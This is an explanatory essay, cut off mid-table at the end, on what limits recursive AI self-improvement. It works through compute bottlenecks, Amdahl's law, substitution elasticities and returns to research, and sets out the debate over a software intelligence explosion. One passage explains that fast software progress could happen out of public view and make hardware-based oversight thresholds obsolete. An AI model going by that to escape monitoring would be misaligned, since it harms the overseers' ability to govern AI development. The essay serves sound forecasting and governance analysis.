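# What limits AI self-improvement once thinking is cheap: data, experiment time, chips and energy

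## The claim that thinking is not the only limit

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems make better AI systems, which then take over the work. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how fast this could go. Much of the argument is about what AI research needs besides thinking: chips, electricity, data, experiments and time.

A small experiment shows where those needs come in. A researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if the easier passages came first. She writes code to sort the text, then requests chips and waits behind other teams in the queue. When chips are free, she trains two small models, one on the sorted text and one on the unsorted text. (Training means showing a model many examples and adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs improve.) Some days later she compares them, works out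 whether the difference is more than noise, and decides what to try next.

Faster thinking shortens four of these steps: having the idea, writing the code, reading the result and choosing what comes next. It doesn't directly shorten the queue or the run, because an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than the researcher still waits for the same chips to do the same arithmetic, unless it finds a way to need less of it. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the company's own work similarly: the "doing" now takes almost no human time but still uses compute (computing power). In one project, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, worked a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. People chose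 the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Whether all four thinking steps have become cheap is open to doubt. Anthropic itself reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) relies on a trial in which agents managed the engineering for open-ended research questions but failed to start over when an approach had plainly reached a dead end. The argument about outside limits assumes, despite these doubts, that machines can supply the thinking.

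Cognitive labour is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or machines do it. Outside inputs are the other things research needs: hardware, electricity, new data, calendar time, and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas, as with the two small models above. The two groups overlap, because AI researchers run on chips too. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among running its AI researchers, running their experiments, training its next model and serving its customers.

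### Good's argument and the gap in it

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones.

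Three years earlier Good (1962) had imagined teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". But a larger machine needs parts and a factory to make them, and a more economical one needs trials to check that it really is more economical. The argument's weakness is that it shows design would become plentiful but leaves open what happens if these other inputs do not.

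The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself "thinkism", in an essay of that name on his website, The Technium. He objects that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. This seems right about particles and cells, but it applies only partly to AI research, which studies computer programs and can run experiments as fast as the chips allow. Kelly also grants that a very capable AI would speed up science. He rules out only instant discovery, which is far from enough to support his conclusion that readers can "relax".

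### Amodei's list of limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the other inputs more systematically. He borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, which is how much extra output comes from a little more of one input while the rest stay the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. To apply this idea to intelligence, Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then offers what he calls a guess at the factors that would limit them.

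- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people all respond at their own pace. Experiments often have to come in sequence, each building on the one before, so a project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can cut.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, small errors grow so fast that even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
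- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical-trial rules and people's habits slow down things that already work in a technical sense.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing outruns light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy, and a square centimetre of chip holds only so many transistors before they become unreliable.

Amodei wrote this list for science in general, mainly with biology in mind, and the importance of each item is different in AI research. The speed of the outside world, which in biology includes how fast cells grow, depends in AI research mostly on how many chips a company has, how long a training run takes and how quickly suppliers can deliver more hardware. Human constraints include permits for power lines and the need for a colleague to approve a change before it goes in.

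He adds that a limit that is strict in the short run may matter less later, because intelligence can work on the limit itself. It can help to build a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. In his view, other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but it "increasingly routes around" them, except for physical laws. In a footnote, he says he expects AI to help create more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit it. He gives no figures there for how soon that will happen.

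Thinking can also be the scarce input. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but by Amodei's account it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used as a general tool for editing genes. If he is right, the delay came largely from a missing idea. He suspects that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting to be made. So a list of possible limits doesn't show which one is holding back a given field at a given time.

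### Three claims that people run together

The binding constraint at a given time is the input whose increase would speed progress most. Once that constraint is relieved, a different input may take its place. The objection to Good makes three claims that differ greatly in strength. The first is that some limit besides thinking exists. The second is that this limit binds soon after thinking becomes plentiful. The third and strongest is that the limit stops compounding, so that improvements in AI no longer bring further improvements sooner.

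François Chollet, an AI researcher, has made both the mildest and the boldest versions of this claim. He wrote that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks", and that opposing processes will then squash the self-improvement. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage in a point-by-point rebuttal. Yudkowsky concedes that limits exist. He writes that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000. That is twenty times less than the increase in thinking speed, but it would still be the largest acceleration in the history of the field.

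Thinking is not the only limit if the research cycle includes at least one step that thought cannot replace, and waiting for chips is such a step. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the claim, but little follows from it because it is compatible with almost any speed of progress.

Whether the limit binds soon depends on quantities, and Yudkowsky's 50 is a guess. Somebody who put the figure at 2 would agree with him that limits exist but disagree about nearly everything that follows. The relevant evidence includes how research output at AI companies has responded to more researchers and more chips, how working researchers think they would cope with less compute, and whether faster coding has led to faster progress in the models. In one early case, Anthropic reports that as Claude came to write more of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck, an example of what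 computer scientists call Amdahl's law. But review is also thinking, and an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes, so more AI thinking may remove this limit. A shortage of chips would be harder to overcome that way.

Evidence about compounding has to cover successive rounds of improvement, because a shortage can slow the work without stopping the feedback. In an invented example, the efficiency of AI software would double in eight months, then four, then two if there were no outside limits. If a shortage of chips made the doublings take twelve months, then nine, then seven, progress would be much slower but still accelerating. If every doubling took twelve months, progress would continue at a steady rate. Only if the doublings took twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven would progress slow from one round to the next.

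Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that smart agents try to get around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He also rejects the inference he calls "bounded, therefore harmless", since a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite. The wheat example is evidence that not every bottleneck is fatal. It is much weaker evidence about speed, because the economy took centuries to develop its workarounds. If a self-improving AI needed decades for each of its own, its progress would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

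AI self-improvement can also slow when every outside input is plentiful. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. These diminishing returns come from the ideas themselves, and more chips would not remove them. A test of whether progress compounds has to allow for both diminishing returns and shortages of inputs.

### Software, chips and factories

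*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of how AI might improve without new hardware. It counts as software essentially everything in an AI system except the computing hardware: the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for obtaining good data, and the extra programs that let a model use tools or work in a team. Software efficiency is how much performance a given amount of compute yields. It covers both the compute needed to train a new model to a set standard and the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Forethought cites OpenAI's measurements, which found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

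An efficiency gain works much like having more chips. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, reports that Amodei calls this a "compute multiplier" and estimates that human-directed research gives a single company roughly a fourfold gain each year. If a training run needs a quarter of the compute, the same chips can do four runs in the time one used to take. Thinking thus makes a fixed supply of chips go further. How much further depends on whether small runs still answer the researchers' questions, since some methods show their benefit only in large models, which use up the compute saved. It also depends on whether the gain applies to experiments or only to training models meant for use.

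Of the three routes by which AI could feed back into its own development, the software-only loop would be the fastest because it needs no new hardware. AI systems improve algorithms, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and those researchers improve the algorithms again. Forethought thinks this loop could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months of the point at which AI can do all the research. It acknowledges that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation might take months. But it argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the loop might keep shortening these delays.

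In the chip-design loop, AI systems design chips that do more arithmetic for the same money or electricity. Abundant AI thinking speeds up the design, but factories still have to make the new chips, and engineers have to test them and install thousands of them, before AI researchers can run on them.

The chip-production loop adds capacity by building more chip factories and more power plants to supply the data centres. AI can help plan and run them, but each round involves construction, heavy machinery and grid connections. Anthropic names chip fabrication, grid expansion and the capacity of data links as possible binding constraints on AI progress, although it considers a stall unlikely.

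The three routes affect one another, and a result about one does not transfer to the others. Better or more numerous chips ease the shortage of experiment compute in the software-only loop. Even if software progress would fade on a fixed stock of chips, AI progress might not, because the stock will probably keep growing, as Forethought points out. Slow factories would also do little to limit AI progress if software alone is enough to keep the loop going.

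For safety, the answer determines how much warning people get and which inputs a government could usefully restrict. If the software-only loop compounds, very dangerous abilities could appear inside a company within months, with no new construction for outsiders to notice. Ball expects AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view. If progress has to wait for chips and power, its pace depends on construction, which takes longer and which outsiders can at least partly monitor. According to Forethought, most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by tracking who owns chips or requiring safety tests for models trained above a certain amount of compute. Fast software progress would soon make such thresholds obsolete, since developers could reach the same ability with less compute. Restricting chips could still slow the research if experiments continue to need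 many of them. Compliance would also be hard to check. Anthropic, which says it would like the world to have the option of a verified pause, warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

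## How a fixed input caps the speed of research

Suppose thinking takes 50% of a typical research cycle, experiments take 40%, and review by colleagues takes 10%. These shares are invented to illustrate the effect of speeding up thinking alone. If thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes only 5% of the original cycle time. Experiments and review still take 50%, so the whole cycle takes 55% of its original time, and research moves about 1.8 times faster (1/0.55).

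The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). With p at 50%, the ceiling is 2. Thinking ten times faster already gives the company a speed-up of 1.8, so infinitely fast thinking would add little more.

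After the speed-up, experiments fill 40/55 of the cycle, or 73%, and are now the binding constraint. If the company then halves the time they take, the cycle lasts 35% of its original length and research is 2.9 times faster than at the start. Review takes as long as it did originally, but its share of the cycle has risen from 10% to 29%. If the company had cut experiment time tenfold instead, the cycle would last 19% of its original length and review would fill more than half of it. Review would then be the binding constraint, and speeding up experiments further would bring little.

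Yudkowsky guessed that thinking a thousand times faster would make progress 50 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that could be right only if everything except thinking took up less than 2% of the research cycle. This is hard to believe for a company whose training runs last days or weeks, unless its researchers used some of their extra thinking to get by with fewer experiments.

Amdahl's law assumes that each discovery needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, done one step after another. But more thinking could reduce the time spent on experiments below the original 40%. A researcher with ten times as long to think might notice that an old result already answers her question, or see on the first day that a run has failed and stop it. The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction, because later discoveries may need more experiments than earlier ones did.

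### Amdahl's law and AI agents

AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) applies the law to AI agents working in parallel. He argues that a researcher gains a lot by going from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem when they direct agents, and he adds that agents built on similar models draw on the same range of solutions. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take.

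He describes two other things that slow research. First, agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Second, people at the top of a company will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. He concludes that progress will look more linear than exponential.

Much of this friction is a shortage of judgement, a form of cognitive labour, so it would ease if AI systems acquired more judgement. Experiment time and the politics of compute would remain as constraints. Lambert doesn't estimate each step's share, so we can't calculate the ceiling from his essay. Whether progress under a ceiling is linear depends on whether the ceiling moves and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

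### A formula that allows substitution

Economists have a formula that lets one input partly stand in for another. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour, each scaled to equal 1 today. The weight on compute is α, so near today's levels, 1% more compute speeds up research by α%. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0.5 and cognitive labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to compute, a company minimising its costs will use about 5% more cognitive labour per unit of compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements.

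If K stays at 1, the inputs have equal weights and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, as in the example above, because the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), which is Amdahl's law for a cycle that is half thinking. The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero. At zero there is no ceiling, and the pace grows with the square root of labour.

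| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The rows barely differ on the left of the table but differ enormously on the right. If a company doubled its cognitive labour, the pace would rise 1.33 times at ρ = −1 and 1.41 times at ρ = 0, a difference too small to detect with any realistic measurement error. Modest increases in labour therefore provide little evidence of where the ceiling is. More compute raises the ceiling in proportion, so twice the chips would double every finite limit in the last column.

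### The compute objection

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses this reasoning against the software-only loop. It starts from earlier estimates that a runaway loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but rejects that condition because research also needs data from experiments. Among fields of software, AI has both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. If thinking and experiments are complements, AI researchers can speed up progress only until they run short of compute.

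To estimate the size of the effect, Epoch AI used a figure from American manufacturing, where economists had put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch thought an elasticity that low would stop a software-only loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. It admitted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, and that an elasticity of 1 or more was possible.

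Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the most detailed answer to this objection, which he calls one of the strongest against such an explosion. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which caps the pace of research at about six times today's. Davidson had heard that published estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

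He gives good reasons to distrust the borrowed figures. They mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also tend to cover short periods. The version of the article on the forum LessWrong compares this with a factory that suddenly has twice as many workers. At first they get in one another's way, but in time the managers reorganise the work. Fast AI researchers might reorganise theirs in days or weeks. These arguments make the manufacturing figure less informative, but they don't show that the right figure for AI is higher.

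Davidson's ceilings also depend on weighting the inputs equally, an assumption that gets less attention. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about 67% of research spending at leading AI companies, and they use that share as a guide to its weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster, which implies a weight near 0.7. Putting 0.67 into the formula lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 7, and at −0.4 from 5.7 to less than 3. Both inputs to that calculation are rough, but the change is large enough that a value of ρ Davidson is comfortable with now gives a ceiling he calls implausible.

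### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson also argues more directly that researchers with abundant thinking and no extra chips could design better experiments, choose more promising ideas and stop failing runs early. As evidence that talent matters this much, Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the researchers were assuming an unchanged stock of chips, their answer fits badly with ρ = −0.4. That value caps the speed-up at 5.7, so the best human staff would already have reached the cap and superhuman AI could add nothing.

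Choosing experiments better can help only as much as current practice is wasteful. If nine experiments in ten teach researchers nothing, even perfect foresight would yield only ten times as many useful ones from the same chips. Experiments would also still take time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

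Davidson also replies that the economic estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. He expects gains in intelligence or speed to suffer less from bottlenecks. Speed does have an advantage over numbers, because a fast researcher can read a result and start the next test at once, while many slow researchers may all have to wait for the same result. But in the CES formula, speed is only another way to increase L. If ρ is negative, the ceiling stays the same however fast the researchers think, so this reply works only if speed and intelligence also reduce the number or length of the experiments.

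### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers could also run smaller experiments. More efficient software already lets them do more runs on the same chips. Davidson thinks this defeats the original objection, because what matters is the number of experiments, and that would no longer be fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already raised the possibility that progress elsewhere in software might do little to reduce the compute that experiments need. Which view is right depends largely on whether researchers can use small models to predict what will work in large ones.

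In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-created past improvements. They compared the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the Transformer, which has largely replaced it. They trained both at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers, and measured the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

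That switch and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested helped by less than a factor of two. The advances that mattered most would therefore have looked much less impressive in a small test, and they conclude that limits on compute could hinder the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

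Their experiments also contain some support for Davidson. Although the models were tiny by current standards, they still showed the Transformer's lead growing with size. A company could test each new idea at several small scales and measure how its advantage changes with size. The other major advance, the better division between model size and data, shows why this is risky. It replaced a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, whose error later researchers traced partly to the small size of the models used to derive it. The two rules gave similar results within the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverged only in larger models.

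The reconstruction extrapolates a trend far beyond the sizes of the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. It includes no experiments on training data, and it stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) became a major source of progress in language models. Such methods may depend on scale quite differently.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, addresses Davidson's argument directly and reaches a middle position. His team added several well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Three of these improvements help at any size, and together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Earlier research credits the Transformer with a reduction of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. Multi-query attention, a technique for saving memory, seemed to offer little when its inventors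 tried it on small models in 2019, but became important once models outgrew the memory of their chips.

Josephson nevertheless doubts that researchers need constant runs at full scale. He thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips are probably enough to identify the promising ideas. Such runs are small for a leading company, though they would have been enormous a few years earlier. His evidence is limited, since his team trained models of only one size and relied on published work to judge which methods depend on scale. If he is right, researchers can save a lot of compute by running smaller tests, but the smallest useful test will grow as the leading models do.

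Davidson adds that progress needs only one route that uses little compute, and he suggests better scaffolding (the extra programs around a model) as one candidate. This is a fair criticism of any formula that uses a single ρ for all research, but he doesn't show that such a route could produce gains of many orders of magnitude by itself.

### What the history of AI shows

The inputs to AI research have already grown at very different rates. A commenter on the LessWrong version estimated that experiment compute had increased by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of people working on the most advanced AI by three or four. If the inputs were strong complements, adding more of the faster-growing one should have become nearly useless. For example, if ρ = −0.4 and compute and labour mattered equally at the start, 1% more compute would speed up research by only 0.01% to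 0.02% by the end of that period. Companies would then have little reason to keep buying chips for research, but they have spent more and more on them.

Davidson found this compelling against the simple formula and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he also saw a way to rescue the objection, which is to replace total compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those large enough to resemble a company's biggest training run. If such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of the biggest run, the number a company can afford is

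E = 100 × total research compute / compute of the biggest run

When both quantities on the right grow tenfold, E stays the same. Davidson guessed that E had fallen slightly over the past decade, while the effective supply of labour had grown by perhaps a factor of ten. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at the start, the benefit of 1% more labour would then have dropped from 0.5% to about 0.3%. Labour would have become less useful but not useless, which is compatible with what happened. So the history of AI is strong evidence against a low ceiling if the scarce input is total compute, but only weak evidence if it is near-frontier experiments. Statistical estimates also depend on this choice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that compute and labour were substitutes when it measured total compute, but complements when it measured near-frontier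 experiments.

In his article, Davidson objects that if the near-frontier version were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. He argues that the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could then, because the biggest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress has not slowed. But labour also grew over that period, which could have kept progress steady. In the formula with ρ = −0.4, ten times the labour would more than make up for half as many near-frontier experiments. Further labour could still run into a ceiling soon.

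Better records of how much compute companies use for experiments of each size would help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That 90% would be enough for hundreds of near-frontier experiments a year, but it isn't public how many of OpenAI's experiments were close to that size. Ho and Whitfill suggest a more direct test, which would assign researchers random compute budgets and measure how much progress each one makes. They concede that checking the results at full scale would take the resources of a leading company.

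### A ceiling of 2 and a ceiling of 30

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute (the compute used multiplied by the software's efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. By Epoch AI's estimate, software efficiency improves by a factor of three to four a year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold gain would take about nine years. It would take four and a half years if research ran at twice today's pace, about a year and a half at 5.7 times, and less than four months at 32 times.

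These times are the shortest the formula allows, because they assume that the company reaches its ceiling at once and that ideas get no harder to find. An explosion as Davidson defines it is possible with a ceiling of 32, but not with one of 2 or 5.7. People on both sides can truthfully say that compute is a bottleneck, since even at ρ = −0.2 a thousand times more cognitive labour would speed up research only about tenfold. But at that pace, nine years of software progress would take less than eleven months.

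## When a feedback loop keeps compounding and when it settles

A ceiling on the pace of research shows how much faster a company could go, but not whether its progress would keep speeding up. In the software-only loop, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, but the next doubling takes more work. Progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

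Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and a certain number of papers doubles their efficiency. At first, one researcher writes a paper a month and needs two papers for the first doubling, which takes two months. If the second doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months, and if the third needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months. The team keeps growing, but the doublings get slower. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. In the model, efficiency then becomes infinite after eight months.

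The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The feedback loop keeps compounding if r is above 1 and settles if r is below 1. In the first example r is 0.63, and in the second it is 1.71. Both examples assume that researchers only think and write, and never have to wait for a chip.

### Adding experiments to the loop

Economists who study innovation use an equation that can include both thinking and experiments:

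growth rate of S = c × (L^a × K^(1−a))^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, and L and K are still cognitive labour and experiment compute. The number a is the weight on thinking, so if a is 0.55, 1% more thinking raises research effort by 0.55%. λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and the constant c sets the starting speed. The part in brackets is the CES formula with σ equal to 1, where neither input puts a ceiling on the pace.

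Suppose AI does all the thinking, so that L rises in proportion to S, while K is fixed. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(aλ), because there are more researchers, and by 2^(−β), because ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates only if aλ is greater than β, which means that r, equal to λ/β, must exceed 1/a. With a at 0.55, the threshold is 1.8, so even Forethought's second toy example would narrowly fail to accelerate if its researchers also needed experiments on a fixed stock of chips.

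Two hypothetical companies illustrate the difference. Both have a = 0.55, λ = 1 and a fixed stock of chips, and both take three months to double their software the first time.

At company A, β is 0.4, so r is 2.5. Each doubling takes 90% as long as the last. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 20 months, and the next ten take seven months. At company B, β is 0.8, so r is 1.25. Company B would have accelerated if thinking had been its only input, but each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and the first ten take more than six years.

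The constant c doesn't affect the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. More productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and a loop can be self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. The current pace of AI progress is therefore poor evidence about whether it will compound.

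Company A's doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation predicts infinitely good software after 30 months. That can't happen, partly because improvements take time to take effect, which the equation ignores. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can be faster than exponential even if the time per loop doesn't approach zero. If every new model took at least a month to train, company A could not fit ten generations into a week, but each generation could still bring a bigger improvement than the last.

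### When chips set the pace

Company B's progress slows towards zero only because its experiment compute never grows. If K grows at a steady rate k, software growth settles where the extra researchers and extra experiments exactly offset the rising difficulty:

settled growth rate = (1 − a)λk / (β − aλ)

For company B, the settled rate is 1.8 times k. If its experiment compute doubles every year, its software doubles every 6.7 months. If the compute doubles only every two years, software progress is half as fast. A sudden rise in researchers' productivity would give the company a burst of progress but leave the settled rate unchanged, because c doesn't appear in this formula either.

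A loop too weak to accelerate on its own can still triple the long-run rate of progress, as it does at company B. Software there doubles 1.8 times a year. If AI did none of the research and the number of human researchers stayed the same, the same growth in compute would produce 0.56 doublings a year.

The formula also assumes that only the chips for experiments increase. If the chips that run company B's AI researchers also doubled every year, its software would settle at four doublings a year, the rate at which it started.

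The growth of compute also depends partly on the software. Cunningham and colleagues include loops in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They derive a condition for acceleration that adds the strengths of these economic loops and the software loop. At company B, progress would accelerate if each doubling of software paid for at least about 47% more experiment compute. The economic loops are slower because the chips have to be made, but they could cause a software loop to compound when it would otherwise settle.

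### Why complements end the acceleration

Everything so far assumes that σ is 1, which favours the software-only loop. If σ is below 1 and K is fixed, more thinking can raise research effort only to a ceiling. Ideas keep getting harder to find as research effort nears that ceiling, so growth must eventually slow for any positive β, however strong the loop was at first.

In this case, the weight on thinking falls from 0.55 as thinking becomes abundant, and acceleration ends once the weight is too small to offset β. Company A, which accelerated without limit when σ was 1, stops accelerating after its software has improved 21-fold if ρ is −0.2 (a σ of 0.83). Its growth rate peaks there, only 25% higher than at the start. With ρ at −0.4, growth peaks after less than a fivefold improvement. With ρ at −0.1, it peaks after about a 430-fold improvement, at a rate 57% higher than at the start.

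Software progress can slow without stopping. If company A's experiment compute doubled every year, its software would eventually settle at 2.5 doublings a year even with σ below 1, because the growth rate approaches r times k when experiments are the scarce input.

The loop could also keep accelerating if better software let the same chips run more useful experiments. If doubling efficiency doubled the number of those experiments, K would in effect grow as fast as L, and the threshold would return to an r of 1, whatever the value of σ. Whether small experiments are enough therefore matters a great deal. A fully proportional gain seems unlikely, because Gundlach and colleagues could see much of past progress only at large scale, but a partial gain would still delay the peak.

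### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Forethought relies mostly on Epoch AI's work on several kinds of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, including one for language models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
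|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch AI |

Six of the seven central estimates are above 1, but only two are above 1.8. One of those two is the estimate for language models, and its range extends well below the threshold.

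The threshold depends on how much experimentation grew during the period the data cover. If experiment compute grew as fast as the number of researchers, the estimates measure λ/β and the threshold is 1.8. If compute grew faster, some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers came from compute, and the threshold is above 1.8. But if the experiments that mattered were near-frontier ones and their number stayed flat, the estimates already measure progress without extra experiments, and the threshold is 1. The dispute about how to count experiments therefore affects r as well as σ.

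These estimates also mostly measure the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. The feedback loop depends on how much research AI can do, which could rise faster than training efficiency because companies use the savings to train more capable models.

### Forethought's simulated explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines these factors in a simulation. An earlier Forethought report examined whether progress would accelerate after full automation, and the simulation, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how fast and how far it would go. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds all compute fixed from then on.

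The first effect is a one-off jump. Cognitive labour rises 900-fold, but research speeds up much less. With a at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times faster, or about 15 times in total. Speed helps more than numbers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden also used researchers' guesses, and chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

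Whether the feedback loop keeps compounding or settles depends on whether r is above or below 1. The threshold is 1 because this version of r, aλ/β, already includes the weight on thinking. The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and adjusts it in five steps.

| Step | Estimate after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
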